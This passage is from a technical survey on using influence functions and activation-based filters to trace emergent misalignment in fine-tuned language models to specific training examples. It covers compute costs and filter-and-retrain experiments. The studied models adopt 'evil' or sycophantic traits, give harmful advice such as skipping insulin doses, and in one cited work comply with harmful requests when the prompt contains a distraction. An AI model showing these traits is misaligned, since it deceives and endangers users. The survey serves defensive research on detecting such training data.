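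The counterpart for a persona would be to rewrite each misaligned answer as an aligned one with the same subject and length, then take the difference between the two gradients. This should cancel surface features more thoroughly than comparing separately sampled answers. However, the rewritten answers would not be the model's own, so the result would not estimate the change in the model's expected score.

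### How much the choice of questions matters

A persona query is built from a sample of questions, so its ranking of training examples is useful only if it doesn't depend too heavily on that sample. Paulo and colleagues tested this by building the score-centered query from 22, 36 or all 44 of their questions. For each version, they divided the training examples into ten equal groups by influence score, trained a separate model on each group, and measured misalignment on the full set of questions. Misalignment varied with a group's rank in a very similar way for all three versions, on each of the three data sets of bad advice about careers, cars and education.

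They also built separate queries from questions about worldview, everyday personal advice, and safety and harm. A ranking based on one category still predicted misalignment on the other two, though slightly less well than a ranking based on the matching category. This test is stronger than the one with the smaller query, because the 22 questions in that query are also in the full set of 44. The result suggests that a question about designing a religion and a question about burning oil pick out many of the same training examples, as expected if fine-tuning strengthened a single character.

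Alternatively, the top-ranked examples may be the ones that teach bad advice most effectively, which could raise misalignment on every kind of question without any shared character. Consistent with this, models that Paulo and colleagues trained on only the least influential fifth of the data also gave less bad advice within the training domain.

The test is also fairly coarse, because two rankings can sort examples into groups that produce the same average misalignment while disagreeing about most individual examples. Paulo and colleagues compare retraining curves here but don't report a correlation between the rankings. The smallest query uses 220 answers, so the results don't cover queries built from only a handful.

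Changing the kind of query seems to matter more than changing the questions. Kowal and colleagues compared the rankings from ordinary influence functions and from Concept Influence, which differ only in the query gradient. The correlation between them was 0.37 to 0.45 on every data set except bad medical advice, the fourth. Rankings from Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter almost always agreed with one another more closely than the latter two agreed with ordinary influence functions, even though Concept Influence uses EK-FAC and the latter two use no gradients. On these data sets, the choice between a persona direction and sampled answers as the query affected the ranking at least as much as the choice to correct for curvature.

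## Memory and compute costs

Computing influence scores with EK-FAC requires fitting the curvature factors, preparing the query gradient, and computing a gradient for every training example. The factors depend only on the model and its training data, so they can be fitted once and reused for every behavior. Each behavior needs its own query gradient. The training gradients don't depend on the query, but storing them takes so much space that many programs recompute them for each new set of queries.

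### Memory for one layer

The exact curvature block of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would take 1.1 petabytes to store in 32-bit numbers. EK-FAC stores about 0.2 gigabytes, with 134 megabytes for the eigenvectors of the two 4,096 by 4,096 factors and 67 megabytes for one corrected eigenvalue per weight.

The EK-FAC factors still take more memory than the model. Bao and colleagues calculate that a weight matrix with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs needs $d^2+p^2+dp$ extra numbers. That is 3 times the size of a square matrix, and 5.25 times the size of a matrix with one side four times as long as the other, a common shape in perceptron sublayers. A model with 32 blocks, each with four 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices and two 4,096 by 16,384 perceptron matrices, has 6.4 billion weights, which take 26 gigabytes. Its factors take 26 gigabytes for the attention matrices and 90 for the perceptrons.

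Memory use limits the size of the models that researchers can study. Quirke and colleagues tested their Bergson library on one server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The largest model it could handle had 72 billion parameters for the gradient dot product and 14 billion for EK-FAC, even though Bergson splits the factors across the GPUs. The size of the factors is a plausible reason. By the formula from Bao and colleagues, the factors alone would take between 384 and 672 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters, and eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each have 640 in total.

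An adapter reduces some of these numbers much more than others:

| For one 4,096 by 4,096 layer | Full weight matrix | Rank-32 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one training example | 67 MB | 1 MB |
| Exact curvature block | 1.1 PB | 275 GB |
| Eigenvectors of the two large factors | 134 MB | 134 MB |
| Corrected eigenvalues | 67 MB | 1 MB |
| EK-FAC total | 201 MB | 135 MB |

The adapter makes each example's gradient 64 times smaller, but the two large curvature factors stay the same size because the adapter has the same inputs and outputs as the frozen layer. So the curvature memory falls by only a third, to about 129 times the size of the adapter.

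### Fitting the factors on less data and fewer layers

Fitting takes two passes over the data, one for the factors $C$ and $S$ and one for the corrected eigenvalues.

Kowal and colleagues save compute by fitting the factors on 5,000 training examples by default. That is plenty for a direction in which most examples have some gradient. If the components are normally distributed, the average of 5,000 squares is typically off by about 2%. The estimate is much worse for rare directions. If only one example in a thousand has a component along some direction, the sample contains about five such examples, and the estimated curvature could easily be off by half. The small sample would hurt the results most for a persona whose gradient lies in rare directions, although damping limits the harm where the curvature is small.

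Leaving out whole types of layer also saves memory. Kowal and colleagues report that attention layers alone performed about as well as perceptrons or a mixture of the two, with substantially less memory, so they use only attention layers. In the 32-block model above, the factors for rank-32 adapters would take 17 gigabytes on the attention matrices and 73 gigabytes on the perceptrons.

Grosse and colleagues made the opposite choice and kept only the perceptrons. Bao and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on a small model with 1.6 million parameters. They compared EK-FAC's scores with those of conjugate gradient, an iterative solver whose results they treated as correct. The rank correlation was 0.612 with all layers and 0.523 with perceptrons alone. They attributed 14.5% of the total influence to the attention layers, which hold 25% of the parameters, but the 14.5% is the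 relative drop in the correlation and doesn't measure influence directly. The finding from Kowal and colleagues is probably the better guide for personas, because it comes from models fine-tuned on misaligned data.

Researchers can also skip layers at regular intervals. Kowal and colleagues computed scores from every second layer, every third, and so on, and correlated them with the scores from all layers. With only one layer in five or six, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for the bad medical advice and the flawed mathematics answers.

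Two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 can still disagree a fair amount about which examples to remove. If the scores follow a bell curve, they share about three quarters of their top fifth, compared with about half at a correlation of 0.65 and a fifth for unrelated rankings. Kowal and colleagues used every attention layer for their main results. Skipping layers also saves less time than memory, because backpropagation still has to pass through the skipped layers to reach the earlier ones.

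It isn't clear which layers are best to keep. A 2022 study concluded that the first layers, which turn tokens into vectors, are the most informative. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested language models of several types and sizes and found that the first layers are not necessarily better than the last. It also found that combining the layers' scores by ranking or voting can work significantly better than averaging them. Because these studies disagree, keeping evenly spaced layers seems safer than keeping only the first or last ones.

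### One averaged query or many

Preparing the query takes little compute when the behavior is a persona. Paulo and colleagues use 440 answers, so they need 440 gradients, less than a tenth as many as for the 5,900 training examples. Multiplying the query by the inverse curvature then takes four matrix products and a division per layer.

Memory is the larger concern. Two hundred adapters of the size in the table together have 52 million parameters, so one query gradient takes 0.2 gigabytes and storing 440 separately would take 92. Without adapters, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes and 440 would take 12 terabytes. Because the influence score is linear in the query gradient, averaging the gradients first gives exactly the same result as averaging 440 scores. Kowal and colleagues therefore add up the gradients of their top answers one at a time and keep only the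 average.

Averaging loses the separate scores, so a researcher can no longer see that a training example affects answers about burning oil but not answers about politics. A compromise is to keep one average per category of question, which takes three vectors for the three categories Paulo and colleagues use.

When researchers need many separate queries, they can compress them so that more fit in memory and a single pass over the training data can score them all. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on storing gradients in compressed form, describes how Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's part of the query with a rank-32 matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

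### Recomputing the training gradients or storing them

The training gradients take far more space than the factors or the query. The full gradient of one example on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes, so the gradients of 25,000 examples would fill 700 terabytes. Keeping only the gradients of the two hundred adapters would reduce this to about 5 terabytes, or 1.2 terabytes for the 5,900 pieces of career advice.

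A program can avoid storing them by streaming, which means computing one gradient, taking its dot product with the query, keeping the score and discarding the gradient. Let $V$ be one layer's part of the query after multiplication by the inverse curvature. That layer's contribution to the score is then

$$-\sum_t g_t^{\top}V x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input activation at token $t$ and $g_t$ is now the gradient of the loss on the real text. The program can therefore calculate the score without ever assembling the gradient matrix. Streaming doesn't require lossy compression and takes almost no disk space, however large the data set is.

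Streaming must be repeated for each new query. Bao and colleagues estimate that one pass takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. That is prohibitive for pretraining data, so they first narrow the data to documents whose embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) are close to the query's. *Select or Project* (2026) uses a keyword search to pick five candidates per query, which removes more than 99% of the comparisons. Filters like these work for facts but are a poor choice for personas. Advice about résumés has little in common with a question about ruling the world, so the filter would discard the examples whose effect the researcher is trying to explain. Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough not to need a filter.

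Instead of streaming, a researcher can write the gradients to disk once and look them up for each new query. Quirke and colleagues recommend this when there are many queries. However, one streaming pass can score all the queries known in advance, so stored gradients are mainly useful when new queries keep coming up after the first results. Bergson can also save the gradients during training, which makes the run an estimated 17% slower. But those gradients are computed at each step's parameters, while the influence formula uses gradients at the final parameters.

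### Compressing the stored gradients

Random projection is the simplest way to shrink a gradient. It multiplies a gradient with $D$ entries by a fixed random matrix with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $D$. Dot products between the shortened vectors equal the original ones on average, and the typical error in cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

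Paulo and colleagues shorten each module's gradient to 256 numbers before computing cosine similarity. If each of the 400 matrices in 200 adapters counts as a module, a training example takes 0.4 megabytes instead of 210, and the whole data set takes 2.4 gigabytes instead of 1.2 terabytes. The typical error for one module is about 0.06, but errors partly cancel across modules, so the error in the total is about 0.003 if the gradient is spread evenly over all 400. This error is harmless only if the true similarities of the 5,900 answers differ by more than 0.003, which is less certain when all the answers are similar pieces of bad advice.

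The random projection matrix can itself be too large to store. The model in *Select or Project* has a full gradient with 1.2 billion entries, which takes 4.7 gigabytes. A single projection matrix for that gradient would take petabytes, so the paper uses a smaller matrix for each of the model's 113 components. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a paper on another attribution library, also covers factor projection, which shortens the input activations and the output gradients separately before multiplying them. All the gradients being compared must be projected with the same random matrices, even when different GPUs compute the gradients, so *dattri-LLM* generates the matrices from a fixed random seed for each layer.

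*LoRIF* compresses gradients further by storing each projected gradient matrix, with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, as a product of two thin matrices of rank $c$. This takes $c(d_1+d_2)$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$, so a 64 by 64 matrix at rank 1 takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Rank 1 retained meaningful attribution quality, and *LoRIF* reports that extra storage is better used for a larger projection than for a higher rank.

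In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose which directions to keep, whereas random projection treats every direction alike. They use EK-FAC to multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of the damped curvature, so that its dot product with a query treated the same way gives the influence score. They keep the EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues, then use principal component analysis to find the best smaller set of directions within those. They store only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number per layer for the coordinates' average size. For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 2, −2) become the signs (+, −, +, −) and the size 2. A query of (1, 0, 1, 1) then gets a score of 2 instead of 3. Such errors tend to average out over thousands of coordinates. Storing signs also leaves room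 for more coordinates, since 16 kilobytes can hold up to 128,000 signs but only 8,000 half-precision numbers.

On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues' method predicted the results of retraining more accurately than the other compression methods they tested, with a sixteenth of the storage per example. On versions of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it was competitive with methods that used more than 100 times as much storage. At less than 16 kilobytes per example, 25,000 examples would take under 400 megabytes, compared with 700 terabytes for the full gradients.

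The OLMo 2 test measured only how well the compressed scores reproduce uncompressed EK-FAC scores, so it would not detect errors in EK-FAC itself. Heo and colleagues keep the steepest directions because these contain most of the variation in the training gradients after the curvature correction. But in the ASTRA work, Wang and colleagues found that flat directions matter a great deal for accuracy on small image classifiers. If a persona's query gradient lies mostly in flat directions, this compression could discard much of it.

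### Measured running times

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples from their data set of extreme political opinions. The last column extrapolates these times to 25,000 examples, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Estimate for 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 s | 8.1 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 8.1 hours |
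| Projection difference | 142 s | 59 minutes |
| Vector filter | 57 s | 24 minutes |

Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model must generate its own answer to every training prompt. The times for the first two methods exclude fitting the curvature factors, so the real gap between them and the two activation-based methods is larger. Kowal and colleagues ran the gradient methods on one example at a time, and larger batches might narrow the gap. Their table doesn't list the hardware, so the ratios between times are more useful than the times themselves.

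Rosser and Lee tried to filter unwanted behaviors out of the training data of OLMo 3 7B. They scored 25,000 examples with EK-FAC in about two hours on eight H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, for a total of about 16 GPU-hours including the fit. Fitting the factors took most of the compute, so each further behavior would add relatively little. EK-FAC used the most GPU-hours of any of their methods, but a language model that read and graded each document cost more overall, partly because it had to reread the documents for every behavior.

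Fitting the EK-FAC factors saves time only when there are enough queries. In tests that Bao and colleagues ran on their small model, the fit took 1.17 hours, after which scoring 500 candidates took 3.6 seconds per query. Conjugate gradient needed no preparation but took 914 seconds per query, so EK-FAC was faster overall for five or more queries. For a single averaged persona query, conjugate gradient would have been faster, and it doesn't have EK-FAC's approximation error. These timings come from a model with 1.6 million parameters, and the break-even point could be different for a model thousands of times larger.

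Quirke and colleagues measured how attribution time grows with the amount of training data. They traced one query on Pythia-160M with gradient cosine similarity, TrackStar, EK-FAC and MAGIC, all on one A100, and increased the number of training tokens by three orders of magnitude. They plot these times next to the time needed to train the model on the same number of tokens. Some steps, such as diagonalizing the EK-FAC factors, take the same time regardless of the number of tokens, so they make up a smaller share of the total as the data set grows.

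They also collected gradients for 10 million tokens on between one and sixteen A100s, using models with 160 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They compared the results with an ideal curve in which the work divides evenly among the GPUs but the startup time stays fixed. On that curve, a job with one minute of startup and 32 minutes of work would take 3 minutes on sixteen GPUs, only 11 times faster than on one GPU. If the model fits on one GPU, each GPU can process its own part of the data without communicating with the others. A larger model has to be split across several GPUs, which have to exchange data throughout the run.

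### The cost of MAGIC

MAGIC, which backpropagates through the whole training run, needs no curvature factors. But it works backward through the training steps, so it needs the training state at every step. For adapters trained with Adam, a state consists of the parameters and two running averages of the same size, which for two hundred adapters is 0.6 gigabytes. The career-advice run has 369 steps, so saving every state would take about 230 gigabytes. If the run updated all 7 billion parameters, the states would take 31 terabytes.

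Programs therefore save only some of the states and recompute the rest. For $N$ steps, the original scheme saves a number of states that grows with $\log N$, but it repeats steps many times, so its compute grows with $N\log N$. Quirke and colleagues added a scheme that saves about $\sqrt N$ states, and its compute grows with $N$. For 369 steps, the program can save every nineteenth state during training, then rerun one stretch of nineteen steps at a time as it moves backward. This takes roughly 19 saved states, or 12 gigabytes for the adapters, and reruns each step about once. The logarithmic scheme would save about 9 states and repeat each step up to about nine times.

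The backward pass also has to differentiate each training step. Because the step is already a gradient computation, differentiating it typically takes a few times as long as running it. Running MAGIC for one query should therefore take as much compute as several training runs. Every further query needs its own backward pass, so averaging the answers into one query saves much more compute with MAGIC than with EK-FAC. Averaging the scores over several random seeds multiplies the compute by the number of seeds.

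### The cost of the retraining test

Filter-and-retrain tests usually take more compute than calculating the scores they check. For the career-advice data, EK-FAC needs two passes over the data to fit the factors and one to score the examples, plus 440 gradients for the query. This takes roughly as much compute as three or four epochs of training, though a program that processes one example at a time will be slower. Retraining 12 times without the top fifth of the examples and 12 times without the bottom fifth takes 24 one-epoch runs on 80% of the data, or about 19 epochs on the full data.

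Comparing methods multiplies the amount of retraining. Testing EK-FAC, gradient similarity and WildGuard with both filters, plus random removal as a baseline, takes 84 runs. Each of the 84 models then answers 440 questions, and a judge grades the nearly 37,000 answers. Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity instead of EK-FAC when they extended their work to ten other models, because it is substantially faster and largely agrees with EK-FAC. This reduced scoring time, but each model still needed the same amount of retraining.

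Rosser and Lee also found that retraining accounted for most of their project's time and cost. Their design covers seven behaviors, four scoring methods and two removal thresholds, which implies 56 retraining runs, not counting random baselines. One experiment, which removed documents in several steps for a single behavior and method, took more than two hours, about as long as the whole EK-FAC computation.

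## Filtering and retraining tests on emergently misaligned models

Retraining takes most of the compute in an attribution project, but it is the most direct way to check a ranking of training examples. The most detailed filter-and-retrain tests on emergent misalignment come from two papers. Paulo and colleagues ranked examples within data sets made up entirely of bad advice, so a method had to tell the most damaging advice from the rest. Kowal and colleagues mixed bad and harmless examples equally, which makes the task closer to sorting bad data from good. The two papers aren't independent, because Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi worked on both.

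### Removing a fifth of the career advice

OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on all 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by influence, removed either the top or bottom 20% (1,180 examples), and retrained on the rest. They repeated this with examples chosen at random and with examples ranked by the WildGuard classifier's harmfulness probabilities.

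| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | barely changed |
| Highest 20% by influence | about 40% |
| Lowest 20% by influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20% by WildGuard | about 47% |

The 12 models retrained for each filter answer 5,280 questions in total, so sampling error alone would be about 0.7 percentage points. Differences between training runs add to that error, but shifts of 5 and 10 points are probably real. The 2-point rise for WildGuard could be chance.

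Moving the cutoff of 3 for counting answers as misaligned slightly up or down, or using the average score instead, gave qualitatively the same result. Scores from the judge, Qwen 3 32B, had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from GPT-4.1-mini.

Removing a fifth of the data also shortens training from 369 steps to 295. To check whether this mattered, Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples so that every model received the same number of updates, and the results hardly changed.

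On the data sets of bad car and education advice, the gap in misalignment between removing the bottom fifth and removing the top fifth was also larger with influence scores than with WildGuard. The team then ran the test on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, each with its own gradient similarity scores. Removing the top fifth always left the model less misaligned than removing the bottom fifth did. The gap was sometimes smaller than for OLMo, but for most models it was larger than WildGuard's.

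This kind of filtering is a weak way to prevent misalignment. The filtered career-advice model still gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, and a developer who knew the whole data set was bad advice would not train on it. The test is useful because it shows whether the scores can distinguish between examples that all look harmful.

### Why random removal changes so little

If every bad example simply added some misalignment, removing a random fifth should have reduced it noticeably. The influence formula predicts no such reduction. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the scores do too:

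$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)=0.$$

This holds for any matrix used in place of $H$, as long as it is the same for every example. The scores of a random fifth of the examples therefore average zero, so the predicted change from removing them is also zero. A one-epoch run doesn't reach a minimum, so the scores sum only roughly to zero at best, but the prediction fits what Paulo and colleagues found.

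A score therefore compares an example with the rest of the data, not with no training. In the model that learns an average, if the other examples average 5, an example with the value 3 pulls the result down. But a model trained only on that example would still move from 0 to 3. In the same way, bad advice with a negative score can misalign a model when nothing worse is in the data. This happened when Paulo and colleagues trained models on only the lowest-scoring examples. The models still became misaligned, though less so.

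The formula predicts the size of the changes less accurately. If the top and bottom scores are equally far from zero, removing either fifth should shift the misalignment rate by the same amount. Instead, removing the top fifth lowered the rate by about 5 points, while removing the bottom fifth raised it by almost 10. Either the lowest scores are further from zero, or the rate does not respond linearly.

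These predictions also assume that the effects of single examples add up, which fails when examples are redundant. Suppose two examples teach the same thing and either one is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so their individual effects sum to zero, but removing both changes the model. The bad career advice data is probably highly redundant, since a small amount of it is enough to make models misaligned.

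### Training on 1%, 5% and single tenths of the data

Paulo and colleagues also reversed the test by training only on selected examples. Training on one percent of the data did not produce substantial misalignment, whichever examples they chose. This result is weak evidence about the examples, because 59 examples in batches of 16 give only four training steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its maximum.

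Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples, or about 19 steps) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900 examples. At this size, the misalignment rate depended heavily on which examples were used, with one selection giving up to 60% and another only 20%. Adding more data lowered the rate, especially when the team selected examples with WildGuard. This is possibly because longer training teaches the model to limit its bad advice to career questions, but the experiments don't test this.

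In a second version, the team repeated the selected examples to keep the number of updates the same as in a full run. With 1% of the data, the model sees each of the 59 examples about a hundred times. Training on the top 1% recovered most of the misalignment from the full data set, while training on the bottom 1% barely raised misalignment. Paulo and colleagues conclude that between 1% and 5% of the bad advice doesn't actively increase misalignment. That estimate comes from training in which a model could memorize its few examples, so the same advice might have a different effect in a normal run.

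Testing only the highest- and lowest-scoring examples can't show whether the scores order the middle of the data correctly. The results so far would also fit a data set with a few very damaging examples, a few that counteract them, and a large middle group in which all examples are alike. To test this, the team sorted the data by score, split it into ten groups of 590 examples, and trained separate models on each.

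The misalignment rate fell, though not at every step, from the most influential tenth to the least influential, so the middle of the ranking also carries information. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment and the bottom tenth about 20 points less. WildGuard's ratings also produced a gradient, but it was shallower on most data sets.

Because these tests are experiments, they establish that the difference between the groups causes the difference in misalignment, which a correlation between scores and wrongness could not do. Like the comparison of query sets, they provide much less evidence about individual examples. They also don't show how examples of different types interact, a limit that Paulo and colleagues acknowledge.

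### How far the narrow task explains the difference

The scores may partly reflect how well an example teaches bad career advice rather than how strongly it evokes a harmful character. A model trained on all the bad advice gave misaligned answers within the training domain about 95% of the time, while one trained on only the least influential fifth did so slightly less than 80% of the time. Paulo and colleagues conclude that differences in broad misalignment partly reflect how strongly the model learned the narrow task.

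This weakens the case that influence scores identify something specific to the persona. The scores could still be correct, since an example that teaches the narrow task more effectively may well cause more broad misalignment for that reason. A researcher could test whether the scores are specific to the persona by building a second query from bad answers to held-out career questions. If the two queries ranked the examples in nearly the same order, most of the ranking would reflect how effectively each example teaches the narrow task. If the rankings differed, a filter based on the broad query should reduce broad misalignment more than narrow misalignment.

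### EK-FAC, gradient similarity and simpler rankings

On the all-bad data sets, EK-FAC filtered slightly better than gradient similarity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature correction, because Paulo and colleagues also divide by the gradients' lengths and compress each module's gradient when they compute similarity, and either change could help or hurt. In practice, gradient similarity gives most of the benefit for this kind of filter and takes less compute.

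Both gradient methods did much better than two simple statistics, each example's training loss and its length. These were reasonable baselines, because the model predicts high-loss examples poorly and long answers contribute more tokens to training. But misalignment rates differed little or not at all between removing the highest-loss and the lowest-loss examples, or between removing the longest and the shortest. So the gradient scores measure more than loss or length.

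Paulo and colleagues had a language model grade wrongness and overconfidence, the two qualities that correlated moderately with influence, as well as how much harm the advice could do, how vulnerable the user was and how subtle the error was. Selecting training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. They say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. It could be a quality they did not grade, or a combination of several.

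WildGuard was the strongest alternative that doesn't use the model's gradients, though Paulo and colleagues think better harmfulness baselines may exist. Its developers built it to decide whether a text is harmful, and its probabilities aren't calibrated for ranking harmful texts by degree. Quirke and colleagues report that a 2025 workshop paper by Louis Jaburi and colleagues found that filtering by attribution reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more. In the 2026 results, attribution has a clearer advantage when every example is bad.

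### Why the better classifier can be the worse filter

Paulo and colleagues also built a data set of half bad and half good advice, which makes the task much easier for WildGuard. They measured how well each method separates the two halves with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard scored 0.9998 and EK-FAC 0.9171. But when they removed each method's top-ranked 20% of examples and retrained, the models trained on EK-FAC's filtered data were slightly less misaligned than those trained on WildGuard's.

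Both results can be true because the AUC counts all bad examples equally, while the retraining result depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a data set has five good examples that have no effect on misalignment and five bad ones that add 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1 points. A perfect classifier ranks all the bad examples first, in no particular order, and has an AUC of 1. An influence method might rank the examples in this order: 5, 4, good, 1, good, 1, good, 1, good, good. It orders 19 of the 25 pairs of bad and good examples correctly, for an AUC of 0.76.

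When the filter removes the top two examples, the influence ranking reduces harm by 9 of the 12 points, while the classifier reduces it by only 4.8 on average. When the filter removes five, the classifier eliminates all 12 points and the influence ranking only 10.

The real experiment is like the case where the filter removes two. Half of the data was bad and the filter removed a fifth of the data, so even a perfect filter would have left three fifths of the bad advice. Every example in WildGuard's top fifth was bad, compared with 96% in EK-FAC's, so out of 100 training examples WildGuard removes 20 bad ones and EK-FAC about 19. EK-FAC is the better filter if the bad examples it removes are, on average, more than about 4% more harmful than WildGuard's, ignoring any benefit from the few good examples that EK-FAC also removes. EK-FAC's lower AUC must come mostly from mistakes in the middle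 of the ranking, which don't affect a filter that removes only the top fifth.

The advantage was small, and Paulo and colleagues also say that WildGuard was as effective as EK-FAC at changing the misalignment rate on the mixed data. When they instead trained on only a fifth of the mixed data, models showed no misalignment if that fifth was the least influential according to EK-FAC or the safest according to WildGuard. Models trained on a random fifth did show misalignment.

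Removing more data should favor the classifier. Rosser and Lee ran a similar test in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, using a dataset that was half risky financial advice. When they removed half of the data, a language model judge and an activation-based classifier both reduced misalignment far more than EK-FAC. A developer who can remove everything that looks harmful therefore has little reason to compute influence scores. The scores help when the filter can remove only part of the bad data, or when no classifier can tell good examples from bad ones.

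### Concept Influence on half-bad data sets

Kowal and colleagues tested four methods: ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with adapters for one epoch on each of four data sets, which covered political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half of each data set was harmless and half was misaligned. In one mathematics problem, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The harmless answer is 72, while the misaligned answer is 144 because it doubles the number for May instead of halving it. The medical set contains much more obvious harm, such as advising a diabetic to skip every third dose of insulin.

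Kowal and colleagues graded the models on two traits, "evil" and "sycophancy", each on a scale from 0 to 100. They ranked the training examples with each method, removed the most or least influential ones, and retrained. Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the "evil" trait in every setting they tried with Qwen. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, they report an "evil" score of about 1 after training on the whole mixture and about 10 after training on the selected subset.

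That increase is partly a result of the design. Half of the full mixture is harmless, so any method that picks out bad examples, even a classifier that only separates bad from harmless, makes the training data about twice as concentrated in bad examples. To show that influence scores find the worst of the bad examples, the paper would need to compare the selected subset with a random sample from the bad half. Paulo and colleagues' experiments on all-bad data are better evidence on this point.

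For Qwen and the "evil" trait, Concept Influence performed best on all four data sets. It used the same curvature approximation as the ordinary influence functions, so its advantage comes from the query. In the other study, which kept the query the same and changed the treatment of curvature, the gap between EK-FAC and gradient similarity was small. However, Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with an average over the highest-scoring responses, not with the score-centered query that Paulo and colleagues use, which might reduce Concept Influence's advantage.

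The ranking of the methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on every data set, and projection difference was best on the opinions and the medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen already scored about 5 for sycophancy before fine-tuning, so it helps to subtract what the model would have said anyway. For Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the other three methods on both traits. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, worked well on Llama, especially for tracing sycophancy in the opinions and medical data. Llama also became less misaligned than Qwen in some settings. Insecure code did not misalign it at all, so there was no misalignment for a filter to remove.

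### Where the activation methods fail

Projection difference and the vector filter beat ordinary influence functions at tracing the "evil" trait when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. Both did much worse on the mathematics errors, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

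This is likely because these scores measure whether a training text expresses the trait. Advice to skip insulin probably activates an "evil" direction strongly. A wrong sum about hair clips does not sound evil, so it should activate that direction about as much as a correct sum does. Fine-tuning on wrong sums can still make the model more "evil" on other questions, but this isn't apparent from the text. The gradient methods can detect this effect because they estimate how training on the example would change the test answers.

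This limit matters especially for emergent misalignment, because in the surprising cases the training data don't resemble the behavior. The activation methods can still screen a data set for openly harmful text, but they are a poor choice for finding out why a model picked up a bad trait from ordinary-looking data.

The team also removed whole groups of examples at once. They grouped the opinions data by sparse autoencoder features, as before, and removed the examples with the most influential features first. Concept Influence again reduced and increased the "evil" trait more than ordinary influence functions did. The difference was largest when the filter removed 25% to 80% of the data.

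Kowal and colleagues offer an explanation for this. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the training examples under Concept Influence, compared with about 50% under ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence was also more precise at identifying misaligned examples once more than half of the data had been removed. That precision may help a researcher describe the cause of a behavior in words, but it is less useful for careful filtering, because filtering by features that cover so many examples will also remove a lot of harmless data.

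### Safety and capability on OpenAssistant

The tests so far use data that researchers made harmful on purpose. Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and rated, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part, choosing this older model because the base version of Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well, which would have hidden the benefit of fine-tuning.

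Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. The team then ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to the "evil" trait and trained on only the safest ones. The vector filter worked best. With 5% of the data, the model reached the same MTBench score of 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8, avoiding about five sixths of the increase.

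Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the error bars, and better on subsets larger than 10% of the data. It makes sense that the vector filter did well here, because toxic conversations express the trait openly, so finding them does not require tracing an effect from one subject to another.

The capability result is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems. Many of the gains from this kind of fine-tuning may come from learning the format of a conversation, which a model can pick up from a small sample. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their data reproduced the effect of the full dataset, so a random 5% of OpenAssistant might also reach a score near 67. The ranking's contribution would then be the lower "evil" score, which is a real but small improvement because even the model trained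 on all the data scored only 2.3 out of 100.

The more pressing question for developers is whether attribution can trace harmful behavior that arises in ordinary post-training without anyone planting it. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) studies this using activations instead of gradients. It represents both the training examples and the changes in test answers during OLMo 2's preference training as vectors, compares them, and groups both by similarity to find unwanted behaviors that nobody specified in advance. One is a tendency to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a distraction. Paulo and colleagues cite the work as evidence that filtering data from real post-training can reduce misalignment.

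### Queries drawn from the evaluation answers

In both studies, the researchers built the query from answers to the questions they later used to measure success. Paulo and colleagues used 44 questions for both purposes, and Kowal and colleagues took the query responses for both gradient methods from their evaluation.

The retrained models aren't trained on these questions, but the ranking can still overfit to them. If several questions involve emergencies at home, examples that affect answers about emergencies will score higher, and the filter will look more effective on this test than on new questions.

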